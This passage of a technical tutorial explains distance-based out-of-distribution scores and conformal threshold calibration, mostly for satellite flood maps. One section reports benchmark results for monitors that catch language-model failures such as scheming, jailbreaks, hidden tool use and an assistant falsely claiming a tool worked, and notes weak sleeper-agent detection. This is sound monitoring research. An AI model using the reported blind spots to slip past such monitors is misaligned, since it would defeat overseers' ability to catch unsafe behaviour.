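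To claim that the selector catches mudflows, the developer must state the assumption that connects mudflows to the ID data. "OOD images lie far away" is too vague to check. A testable assumption is that, in the embedding space of this version of the encoder, every image of a volcanic mudflow is more than 0.4 from every ID image. The agency can try to refute this by collecting mudflow images and measuring the distance from each to its nearest reference image. One image within 0.4 disproves the assumption. If all of them lie farther away, the agency has evidence of a low missed-OOD rate for mudflows like those it tested, but not proof that the gap holds for every mudflow. If the selector is fitted, the agency should hold out whole volcanoes as well as single images, as Lee and Kang held out whole datasets.

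The developer should also report how often the task model fails on familiar scenes with a low distance score, because the distance does not measure the conditional risk. If those failures are common, the selector needs a second signal, such as the model's own uncertainty.

When an event has no recorded images, a reviewer can describe another kind of OOD input that is consistent with the same ID data and that the selector would accept. If the planners consider this input plausible, the developer has to narrow the claim or use information from outside the ID data. For example, a volcano observatory may know that an eruption has begun. The agency could then send every image of the valleys below that volcano to the analyst, regardless of its distance score.

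## Testing whether distance tracks error in a real model

Measuring how far mudflow images lie from familiar ones tests an assumption about geometry. The planners also need to know whether high-scoring maps fail more often than low-scoring ones. The agency can learn this only from maps whose accuracy it was later able to check.

### A test procedure

1. Write down what counts as a failed map before computing any scores.
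2. Split the maps by flood, so that no flood supplies both fitting data and test data.
3. Choose the formula, the encoder layer and settings such as $k$ on the fitting floods, then freeze them.
4. On the test floods, compare the score with random rejection and with the model's own confidence.
5. Train a classifier on the embeddings to find out whether they contain the needed information at all.
6. Repeat the comparison separately for each type of shift.

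A model can perform better or worse than chance depending on how failure is defined. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, tested models that detect security flaws in C and C++ code. Their data paired every flawed function with a version in which a programmer had fixed the flaw. On software projects absent from training, their CodeBERT model classified 51.7% of functions correctly, slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. But it classified both functions correctly in only 18.9% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing.

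Splitting by flood matters because engineers cut large satellite scenes into small patches. If one patch of a flood is in the fitting data and another is in the test data, the second will resemble the first and the model will probably map it well, so the test partly measures how well the model has memorized that flood. Ievtushenko and colleagues went further by holding out whole projects, all flaws disclosed in 2024, and whole groups of similar fixes. For the same reason, the agency should calculate its margins of error by resampling whole floods instead of single patches.

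A distance score must at least beat random rejection. The model's own confidence is a harder baseline to beat, and most models provide it with no extra computation. A distance score that beats random rejection may still add nothing to confidence, so the agency should also check whether combining the two ranks failures better than confidence alone.

Results need to be reported separately for each type of shift because a pooled figure can mislead. Suppose the test set has 100 desert maps, of which 10 failed, and 100 delta maps, of which 50 failed. Every delta map gets a higher score than every desert map, but within each landscape the score is unrelated to failure. The pooled error AUROC is then 0.74, but labeling each map "desert" or "delta" would give the same result, and the score doesn't help the analyst decide which delta map to open first.

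### Burn scars, floods and landslides

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues carried out much of this comparison for *SHRUG-FM*. They kept their F1 limit of 0.6 for burn scars but lowered it to 0.5 for landslides because that task is harder. The table gives their reported AURC for each score, where lower is better. "Disagreement" is how much the predictions of several copies of the task model differ, and "fused" is the decision tree that combines all the signals.

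| Task | Failure rate (about the AURC of random rejection) | Distance ÷ spread | NCDD | Disagreement | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn scars | 0.33 | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| Floods | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| Landslides | 0.53 | 0.614 | 0.451 | 0.491 | 0.392 |

Distance tracks error slightly better than the model's disagreement does on burn scars, but it is useless on its own for floods. Accepting only the closest half of the flood maps leaves a selective risk of 0.211, so the analyst would gain nothing by checking the other half. Accepting the half with the least disagreement lowers the risk to 0.108.

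The landslide figure of 0.614 is worse than random rejection, but the test set had only 68 images. If $n$ independent images have failure rate $p$, the AURC of a random ranking varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 68 images and a failure rate of 0.53, the standard deviation of a random ranking's score is 0.06. About 15% of random rankings would score at least as far from 0.53 as the distance did. The NCDD result looks good but is no more conclusive. The real uncertainty is larger, because the landslide dataset comes from 28 events and patches from the same event resemble each other. The "± 0.000" that the paper prints beside both scores covers variation between repeated training runs but not variation from which images were in the test set. On floods, with 1,936 test patches, the standard deviation would be about 0.01 if the patches were independent,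 so chance is a poor explanation for the fused selector's 0.115.

The fused selector has the lowest AURC on all three tasks, but an agency works at a particular coverage. On floods, its selective risk at 50% coverage is 0.107, practically the same as for disagreement alone. At 75% coverage it is 0.149, slightly worse than the 0.139 for disagreement. Its advantage on floods therefore comes mostly from coverages below 50%, where the analyst would have to check most of the maps. The selector also depends heavily on the task model's uncertainty signals. When Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues removed them, its AUROC for predicting failed flood maps fell from 0.725 to 0.524. Distance and terrain seem to help with floods mainly by refining those signals.

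### Is the information in the embedding at all?

A distance score can fail because the embedding lacks the information that separates good maps from failed ones, or because the formula does not use that information. To help tell these cases apart, the agency trains a supervised probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the embedding alone whether a map failed. It can train a second probe to predict whether the image is ID or OOD. The agency then tests each probe on floods that were not in its training data.

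| Distance score | Probe | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | the distance uses the information | keep the score |
| poor | good | the information is there, but the distance misses it | another formula, or a selector fitted to labelled failures |
| poor | poor | the embedding lacks the information | another layer or encoder, or outside data |
| good | poor | the probe had too few labels | more labelled maps |

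A linear probe needs to be tested on held-out images. With 512 numbers in each embedding and 68 images, it can almost always separate any two groups perfectly on the images used to fit it, even if the groups were assigned by tossing a coin. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels is a useful check, because the shuffled probe should score about 0.5 on held-out images. A good ID-versus-OOD probe cannot replace a selector, since it may only have learned to recognise one particular OOD dataset, as Lee and Kang found with fitted detectors.

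Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, shows how much the results of distance scores and probes can differ. The study used 13 versions of a model that classifies skin lesions. The ID images were photographs from ISIC 2018, taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The OOD images were smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20. For each version, Tran applied several distance scores and three kinds of probe to the same embeddings of 16 numbers.

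| Method | AUROC, dermatoscope versus smartphone |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.40 |
| Cosine distance to the nearest class average | 0.42 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance ($k=10$) | 0.41 |
| Linear probes | 0.72–0.75 |
| Random-forest probe | 0.80–0.82 |

The distances were worse than chance because the smartphone photographs lay closer to the training data than new dermatoscope images did. In one group of models, the median squared Mahalanobis distance was 8.6 for smartphone photographs and 13.5 for ID test images. Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to only about 0.60, and a developer without smartphone photographs would have no reason to reverse it.

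This is an unusually hard case because the training was designed to hide the difference. It used a domain-adversarial method, which rewards a network for embeddings that do not reveal where an image came from, and applied it to these same smartphone photographs. Developers choose such methods so that a diagnosis doesn't depend on the camera. Tran also tested one conventional network, whose distance scores averaged 0.83 and whose probes reached 0.98 or more. That network differed in architecture, embedding size and training, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the failure the adversarial training caused. Tran also did not measure wrong diagnoses. Still, the study is a good reason for developers who train a model to ignore differences between hospitals or cameras to test their distance score on those differences.

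Li and colleagues used a similar check on four ordinary image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their "oracle" was a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD embeddings, which no deployed detector would have. Even the oracle could not fully separate ID from OOD embeddings on the harder OOD datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on those features. This is a slight overstatement, because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one finds. In Tran's test, for example, the random forest beat both linear probes.

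Li and colleagues then looked at the information that the distance misses. Only some directions in an embedding separate ID inputs from a given kind of OOD input. They found the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD embeddings together, kept the number of directions that worked best, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance from those alone. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

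A developer would need OOD data to choose the directions behind this improvement, and directions chosen on one kind of OOD data may not help with another. In one network, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects from unseen classes, worsened detection for images of textures and of plants and animals. An agency that tuned its directions on oil spills could therefore become worse at detecting mudflows.

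In their smallest example, which leaves almost nothing to tune, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance barely separated the dogs from the familiar classes (AUROC 0.537), which is a case of feature collapse. The network has no dog class, so it mislabels every dog, and missing an OOD input here also means missing an error.

### Farther away, but how much worse?

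Ievtushenko and colleagues' study is especially relevant to the planners because it measured errors directly. They sorted 1,690 test functions by distance from the training data and divided them into ten equal groups. CodeBERT's accuracy was 83.4% in the closest group and 47.9% in the farthest. The error AUROC was only 0.593 despite this gap, because it also depends on how well distance ranks the functions in between.

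Using distance to select which answers to accept improved accuracy by a small amount. In the closest 30% of functions, the model was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% over the whole test set. More than a quarter of the accepted answers would still have been wrong, which is far too many for a security team that wants to skip its own review.

Flaws disclosed in 2024 lay farthest from the training data, with an average distance of 0.705, and the model judged 57.4% of those functions correctly. It judged only 51.7% of functions from unseen projects correctly, although they were closer, at about 0.65. A single distance threshold for all shifts would therefore flag a larger share of the 2024 functions than of those from unseen projects, even though the latter needed review more. Some kinds of flaw were also hard for the model to judge despite not being far from the training data. Accuracy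 was only 54.2% on "use after free" errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, even though their average distance was moderate and the training data contained many examples.

A different measure worked better for false alarms, where the model called repaired code flawed. Ievtushenko and colleagues compared a function's distance to flawed training examples with its distance to repaired ones. The model raised a false alarm on 9.4% of the repaired functions with the lowest risk on this measure and on 58.8% of those with the highest. The error AUROC was 0.636, which is not directly comparable with 0.593 because it covers only repaired code. The measure's advantage over plain distance is that it accounts for whether the nearby training examples are flawed or repaired.

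They also compared distance with the confidence of a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% in the closest group to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. Confidence alone would therefore be a weak sign that a function is unfamiliar. It could still separate right from wrong answers within each distance group, so the averages don't show which signal ranks errors better.

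Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) address that question in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a large comparison of detectors. They used two kinds of image classifier: a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned. They used a separate model's embeddings to sort the OOD datasets into near, middle and far. Their measures were AURC and AUGRC, a variant that counts accepted failures as a share of all inputs instead of just the accepted ones. For each setting, they reported the group of methods that were not statistically distinguishable from the best.

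For ordinary mistakes on ID images, scores based on the classifier's output probabilities performed best with both kinds of network. This fits the theory, since a familiar but ambiguous image need not be far from the training data. With the convolutional network, scores that use the geometry of the embeddings, such as closeness to class averages, neighbours or decision boundaries, became the best as the OOD data grew more distant. With the transformer, other methods did best, including one that uses the size of the model's gradients and one that measures how poorly a compressed description of the training data reconstructs an embedding.

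Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how tightly training clusters each class. In the convolutional networks trained on many classes, each class had shrunk to a compact cluster around its average, so closeness to an average was informative. The fine-tuned transformer kept looser clusters. The best score for one network may therefore not be the best for its replacement. They tested only small image-classification datasets and tuned the settings for AUGRC, so a flood-mapping agency can reuse their method of comparison more safely than their rankings.

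### Where distance does well

The strongest evidence in favour of distance comes from cell biology. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict how suppressing one gene changes a cell's gene activity. They combined three foundation-model encoders with the same type of decoder and tested them on four human cell lines, with about 1,000 held-out genes in each. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and observed changes across many other genes.

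Their score works in the space of outputs. It takes the response that the model predicts and finds the distance to the most similar response in the training data:

$$d(p)=\min_{q\,\in\,\text{training}}\big(1-\cos(\Delta_p^{\text{pred}},\Delta_q)\big)$$

Here $\Delta_p^{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted change in gene activity for gene $p$, and $\Delta_q$ is the measured change for a training gene $q$. The rank correlation between this distance and accuracy averaged 0.81 in magnitude, where 1 would mean the distance orders the predictions perfectly. An oracle distance, which uses the response later measured in the laboratory, reached 0.88. The 10% of predictions with the smallest distances were about twice as accurate as the average.

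For example, the gene *RPL6* helps build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. Suppressing other ribosomal genes has similar effects, and the training data contained several such experiments, so the models predicted the response to suppressing *RPL6* well. No training response resembled that of *SNAPC5*, and all three models predicted it badly. A single threshold of about 0.10 accepted the *RPL6* prediction and rejected the *SNAPC5* prediction with every encoder.

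Zhang and colleagues also found a reason for the relationship. The decoder's first layer represents each suppressed gene by a direction within a small space that the training genes determine. Keeping at most 32 of its 328 dimensions preserved the accuracy. When the researchers gave one gene's direction to another, the prediction usually followed the swapped direction. The model therefore predicts well when it can build a response from ones it has already seen, but it cannot produce a truly new one. Distance predicts error here because a lack of similar training responses causes much of the error.

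The score can still miss an error when a model predicts a familiar response for a gene whose real response is different, because the distance is then small. This may be why the score weakened when the researchers removed whole families of related genes from training. In nine of twelve combinations of encoder and cell line, a larger distance still went with lower accuracy. In the other three, it went with higher accuracy, though too weakly to rule out chance. Resampling whole gene families instead of single genes roughly doubled the margins of error in other comparisons in the study, which illustrates why the agency should resample whole floods.

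A second favourable result concerns the size of the foundation model. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted one Mahalanobis distance to all ID embeddings, without class labels and without changing the encoder. These are the AUROC values for three sizes of DINOv3, an image model:

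| DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 versus SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 versus NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The first dataset in each pair is in-distribution, and all three pairs are hard because both datasets contain everyday objects. The simple distance worked clearly better with larger models, and the choice of detector mattered less. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the Mahalanobis distance and a more complex detector shrank from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one.

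The evidence that larger models do better was weaker for the Qwen3 language models. On a test with user requests outside a system's known topics, AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.903 as the model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On a test with text from other collections, it fell from 0.939 to 0.934 and then rose to 0.951, while the much older model BERT reached 0.965.

Barkley and colleagues measured whether the distance detects OOD inputs, not whether a model makes mistakes on them. Distance could track error less closely as models get larger. If a larger encoder both separates an unfamiliar desert from its training data and helps the flood model map it correctly, the selector will flag more good maps. The agency would have to repeat the error test with the larger model before drawing any conclusion about its planners' risk.

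### Unsafe answers from language models

For language models, a failure can be an answer that helps a criminal or deceives the user. Developers often run a guard model, a second model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether a distance score can catch failures that the guard misses. Commercial guards have learned from huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find failures that are new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, and tested them on those seven.

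In one of these kinds, the assistant tries to use a software tool and fails, but tells the user that the tool worked. Tools always worked in the training data, so the guard had learned to treat such conversations as safe. The hope was that a distance score would flag the error message as unusual.

The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* lists the monitor's recall for each kind of failure, with a guard built on Gemma 2 9B. Recall here is the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags when it wrongly flags 1% of safe in-distribution conversations.

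| Kind of failure | Guard alone | Guard + Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.9% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 48.0% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 17.4% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Adding the distance to the guard helped with all seven unfamiliar kinds of unsafe conversation, raising the average share caught from 31% to 40%. The leaderboard's overall figures are higher, at 38.8% for the guard and 46.7% for the combination, because they also include a familiar kind, of which both monitors catch about 91%. Feng and colleagues found that adding OOD detection increased recall by more than switching to a guard with 20 times as many parameters.

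The combination still misses most of these failures. Insecure code is the most surprising case, because Feng and colleagues included it as an example that differs strongly from the training data. The combination flagged only 1.8% of it, hardly more than the 1% of ordinary safe conversations it flagged by mistake. People can see that a programming answer with a hidden flaw is unlike the training failures, but that does not make its embedding score as unusual.

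The 1% false-alarm rate also covers only familiar safe conversations. The benchmark includes safe conversations translated into Swahili to test harmless shifts, but the leaderboard lists no results for them, so a developer does not know how many harmless users the monitor would flag just because they write in another language.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested an even simpler score, which averages the embeddings of known safe answers and rates a new answer as safer the closer its direction is to that average. A published detector for sleeper agents, models that misbehave when their input contains a hidden trigger, uses this score. In two datasets with human safety labels, Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe answers to the same questions, so that topic could not distinguish them. Across four encoders, the AUROC for recognising safe answers was between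 0.457 and 0.545, about the same as guessing. In one of the datasets, ranking answers by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

The weakness is easy to derive. With all embeddings scaled to length one, let $a$ be the length of the average safe embedding, and let $b$ be how far the average unsafe embedding extends in the same direction. The average safe answer then scores higher than the average unsafe one by

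$$a-b$$

We can learn $a$ from safe examples, but not $b$. If $a$ is 0.6, safe answers score higher on average than unsafe ones when $b$ is 0.5 and lower when $b$ is 0.7, but the safe examples look the same in both cases.

When Kadadekar added unsafe examples and scored answers along the line from the unsafe average to the safe average, the AUROC rose to between 0.588 and 0.738 on the same embeddings. As few as 80 to 634 labelled unsafe answers to other questions gave most of this improvement. The negative result applies to closeness to a single average, not to the Mahalanobis distance that Feng and colleagues used. Also, many of Feng's failures differ from the training data in topic or format, whereas Kadadekar held the topic fixed.

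### Conditions for success

Distance tracks error best when the model fails for lack of similar training examples, as it did with the suppressed genes, where Zhang and colleagues could identify the part of the decoder responsible. It is a poor guide to error when the model fails on familiar inputs because they are ambiguous or difficult, as with "use after free" errors. The agency can estimate which kind of failure its model has by reading through its failed maps.

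The embedding must also preserve the relevant difference in directions that affect the computed distance. Larger pretrained encoders seem more likely to do this, while training that obscures the difference, or can succeed without it, makes it less likely. The agency can use the probe to check whether the difference is preserved before spending months adjusting formulas.

Using a distance related to the task also helps. The cell-biology score compares predicted responses with measured ones, and the better scores for repaired code and unsafe answers use examples from both sides of the decision. *SHRUG-FM* measures distance from unlabelled pretraining images, which contain no information about what makes a flood hard to map. This may partly explain why it did poorly on floods, although the same distance worked on burn scars. The agency could test whether adding the labelled floods as a second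 reference improves the ranking.

Success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on another. At the same false-alarm rate, detection ranged from 1.8% to 87.9% across kinds of unsafe conversation, and the code farthest from the training data did not have the most errors. If the score ranks failures well on river floods but no better than chance on coastal ones, the agency can set a suitable threshold and let river maps close to the training data skip analyst review, but it should keep sending all coastal maps to the analyst.

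## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

An agency whose score ranks failures on river floods better than chance still has to choose a threshold. It can use a calibration set to calculate one with a formal guarantee. The guarantee holds for any score, good or bad, so a reviewer has to check which error rate it limits and which cases it averages over.

### A limit on false alarms

The agency first computes the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ of $n$ in-distribution (ID) images that it kept out of training. The conformal p-value of a new image $x$ is

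$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where # counts the calibration scores at least as high as the new one. A small p-value means that few calibration images look as unfamiliar as the new image. If $n=999$ and four calibration scores are at least as high, the p-value is $(1+4)/1000=0.005$. A selector that flags p-values of 0.05 or less flags every score above the 50th highest calibration score.

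*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to detect outliers. To see why it limits false alarms, suppose the new image is also ID and exchangeable with the 999 calibration images. If no two of the 1,000 scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank. The selector flags the image only if its score is among the top 50, which happens with probability 50/1000, or 5%. Ties only raise p-values, so they cannot add false alarms.

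The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself, which means no p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$. With 18 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so the selector could never flag anything at the 5% level.

The proof does not depend on the score being a distance. If the agency replaced its score with a random number between 0 and 1, that number would still be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, and the selector would still flag 5% of ID images. But it would also flag only 5% of mudflows, which are out-of-distribution (OOD), so its missed-OOD rate would be 95%. A valid conformal p-value is therefore not evidence that a selector catches OOD inputs.

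In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) detect text written by language models using the hidden states of a frozen language model, to which they add a learned vector. They set the threshold on human-written texts, and their bound on the rate of false accusations requires no model of how human texts are distributed. To bound the rate of missed machine-written text, however, they assume that the embeddings follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere.

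### Unlucky calibration sets

The 5% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new images, but the agency has only one calibration set. If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the true false-alarm rate of the resulting threshold follows a known law. With a target of $\alpha$ and $\ell=\lfloor(n+1)\alpha\rfloor$, it is

$$\mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\;n+1-\ell)$$

For 999 images and a target of 5%, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution across calibration sets. Its average is 5%, and 95% of calibration sets give a rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Liang and Li's theorem gives a much looser guarantee. With 999 texts and 95% confidence, it allows a deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so a target of 5% could result in a false-alarm rate of 9.4%.

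With a smaller calibration set, the true rate is more likely to be well above the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works out the case of 30 calibration scores and a target of 10%. The true rate is above 15% for about 15% of calibration sets, and above 20% for about 4%.

The agency can protect itself by flagging only scores above the 39th highest of its 999 calibration scores, instead of the 50th. The true false-alarm rate is then at most 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The agency has to choose the rank before looking at the scores. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction that holds for all thresholds at once, so a user can choose one after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

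A shared calibration set also makes p-values dependent on each other. Suppose the agency wants to know whether a day's batch contains any OOD images. It could use Fisher's combination test, a standard way to merge p-values, but the test assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when a large batch has three times as many images as the calibration set, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

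The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this dependence. It limits the average share of flagged images that are ordinary, which helps an analyst whose queue might otherwise be mostly false alarms. With $m$ new images, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, then flags the images with the $k$ smallest p-values. For 200 images and a limit of 10%, flagging a single image requires a p-value of at most 0.0005. With 999 calibration images, no p-value can be that small, so the procedure could never flag a mudflow image alone.

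### A limit on selective risk

The planners care about wrong maps, and to limit those the agency needs calibration maps whose accuracy it has checked. Suppose it fixes a threshold beforehand, and the selector accepts 400 of its calibration maps, of which 8 failed. The observed selective risk is 2%, but the true one may be higher. The exact upper bound $b$ with 95% confidence solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{8}\binom{400}{j}b^j(1-b)^{400-j}=0.05$$

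The bound is about 3.6%, the failure rate at which a sample of 400 would contain eight or fewer failures only 5% of the time. If the calibration maps are independent draws from one population, the accepted ones are independent draws from the population of accepted maps, so the bound applies to selective risk.

Hoeffding's inequality, which developers often use because its formula is simple, gives only 8.1% for the same data. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) shows how much the choice of bound matters for small samples. With 200 calibration cases, a limit of 10% and a correction for trying every threshold, Hoeffding's inequality needs 380 accepted cases without a failure, which is more than the calibration set contains, while the exact bound needs 73.

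### The cost of trying many thresholds

A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one with an acceptable observed failure rate has no guarantee that the true failure rate is acceptable. Zhou and Wang simulated this practice with 200 calibration cases and a 5% limit on the failure rate. The true failure rate exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common failures were.

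The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability equally among the thresholds. If each of 100 bounds has at most a 0.05% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%, so the agency may pick whichever threshold it likes. For a threshold with 8 failures among 400 accepted maps, the bound becomes:

| Thresholds tried | Error probability for each | Upper bound on selective risk |
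|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed beforehand | 5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 6.3% |

If the planners' limit is 5%, the same data are good enough for a developer who tried ten thresholds but not for one who tried 100, so a reviewer should ask how many the developer tried.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search to keep the number of tests small. The method sorts the $m$ calibration cases by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the limit, the search moves to a looser threshold, and if not, to a stricter one. It takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, so with 1,000 maps there are ten tests, each with a tenth of the error probability. On ImageNet, this gave a top-5 error of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence, at almost 60% coverage. A top-5 error means that the right class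 is not among the model's five best guesses.

Their proof sketch has a gap because it treats each tested threshold as fixed in advance, when the search chooses each one based on earlier results. Ten steps can lead to any of about 1,000 thresholds, and a cautious reviewer would correct for all of them.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a more general method that avoids this problem by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of failures if the true risk were exactly at the limit. The developer can then combine the tests with a Bonferroni correction or with fixed-sequence testing, which usually certifies more thresholds.

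In fixed-sequence testing, the agency lists its thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration labels. It tests each in order at the full 5% level and stops at the first that fails. No further correction is necessary, because the procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Suppose the agency has 1,000 labelled calibration maps and a limit of 5%:

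| Threshold | Accepted | Failures | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 1 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 3 | 0.009 |
| 1.2 | 400 | 8 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 | 600 | 20 | 0.032 |
| 2.0 | 800 | 34 | 0.19 |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies the first four thresholds, so the agency can use a threshold of 1.5 and accept 60% of its maps. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.01 and certifies thresholds only up to 1.2, which would accept 40% of the maps. A developer looking only at observed failure rates would choose 2.0, where 34 of 800 maps failed (4.25%), but a true failure rate of 5% would produce 34 or fewer failures 19% of the time.

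The order in which thresholds are tested has to be a good guess. If the procedure starts at the strictest threshold and only 50 maps are accepted there, the p-value is 0.077 even with no errors, and the procedure would stop before certifying any threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also control two error rates at once. In one experiment, a system either rejected an image as OOD or returned a set of possible classes. They chose two thresholds so that, with 90% confidence, the system would reject at most 5% of ID images and omit the true class from at most 1% of the sets it returned. In testing, it also rejected more than 99% of the OOD images, which came from ImageNet, but the guarantee doesn't cover that rate.

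Developers can apply these methods to a foundation model's outputs without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues name *Learn then Test* as a way to set the threshold for their cell-biology score. For language models, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which uses upper confidence bounds to limit the error rate among accepted answers.

A weak score can make a valid guarantee useless. Zhou and Wang computed nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores from the embeddings of BEATs, a pretrained audio model, to detect faulty machines by their sound. Half the recordings came from faulty machines, and the scores reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.65. At limits up to 20%, the certified methods accepted almost no recordings.

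### Controlling an average loss

*Learn then Test* protects against unlucky calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee, on the average loss over calibration sets and new cases together, but it usually accepts more cases.

For the agency, let the loss be 1 if the selector accepts a map that turns out to be wrong, and 0 otherwise. If $K(t)$ of the $n$ calibration maps are accepted failures at threshold $t$, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

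$$\frac{K(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

In the table of 1,000 maps, this ratio is 21/1001 (2.1%) at a threshold of 1.5 and 3.5% at 2.0. With $\alpha$ at 3%, the agency would choose 1.5 from the listed thresholds.

The proof again uses exchangeability. If the agency already knew whether the next map would fail, it could choose the loosest threshold at which at most 3% of all 1,001 maps were accepted failures. The next map is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its chance of being an accepted failure would be at most 3%. In practice the agency does not know the outcome, so it adds the extra 1 to count the next map as a failure. The resulting threshold is at least as strict, and because a stricter threshold cannot create an accepted failure, the chance is still at most 3%.

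This limits the share of all maps that are both accepted and wrong, but the planners want to limit the share of accepted maps that are wrong, which can be much higher. If 3% of all maps are both accepted and wrong, then 5% of accepted maps are wrong when coverage is 60%, and 30% are wrong when coverage is 10%.

Putting selective risk directly into the formula does not work, because selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if one of ten accepted maps is a failure, selective risk is 10%, but a stricter threshold that keeps only five of them, including the failure, raises it to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise like this, the true average loss can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

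Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, use a different method to control the risk among trusted cases. They compute an e-value for each new case from the calibration data. An e-value is a non-negative number whose product with the case's unknown risk is at most one on average, so a large e-value is evidence of a small risk. The method handles graded losses as well as pass-or-fail ones, and Bai and Jin applied it to drug discovery, health risk prediction and language models.

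*Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models under Missing Modalities* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two shares. It studies multimodal models, which combine several types of input, such as sound and video, in cases where some inputs are missing. The method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output using similar labelled examples. Because a correction can make a prediction worse, a second score decides whether to apply it. The researchers counted a correction as harmful if it raised the loss by more than a set tolerance, and used conformal risk control to keep applied harmful corrections to 20% of all cases.

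Applying every correction pushed the measured rate above the 20% limit on six of seven groups of benchmarks. With the calibrated threshold, the rate never exceeded 20.5% for any score tested, and it was often well below 20%. Even a random score reached only 20.2% on its worst benchmark. These small excesses are compatible with a guarantee on the average. The random score was less useful, however, improving accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on benchmarks of how drugs bind to proteins, compared with 8.4 for the learned score.

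Between 17% and 32% of the corrections the system applied were harmful, depending on the benchmark. Pham Cong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not certify any individual correction or limit the rate of harm among applied corrections. It also requires exchangeability and labelled data from the conditions of use. When they moved the whole correction system to a different pattern of missing inputs, the harm rate reached 52% on one benchmark.

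### Why the guarantee cannot cover each map

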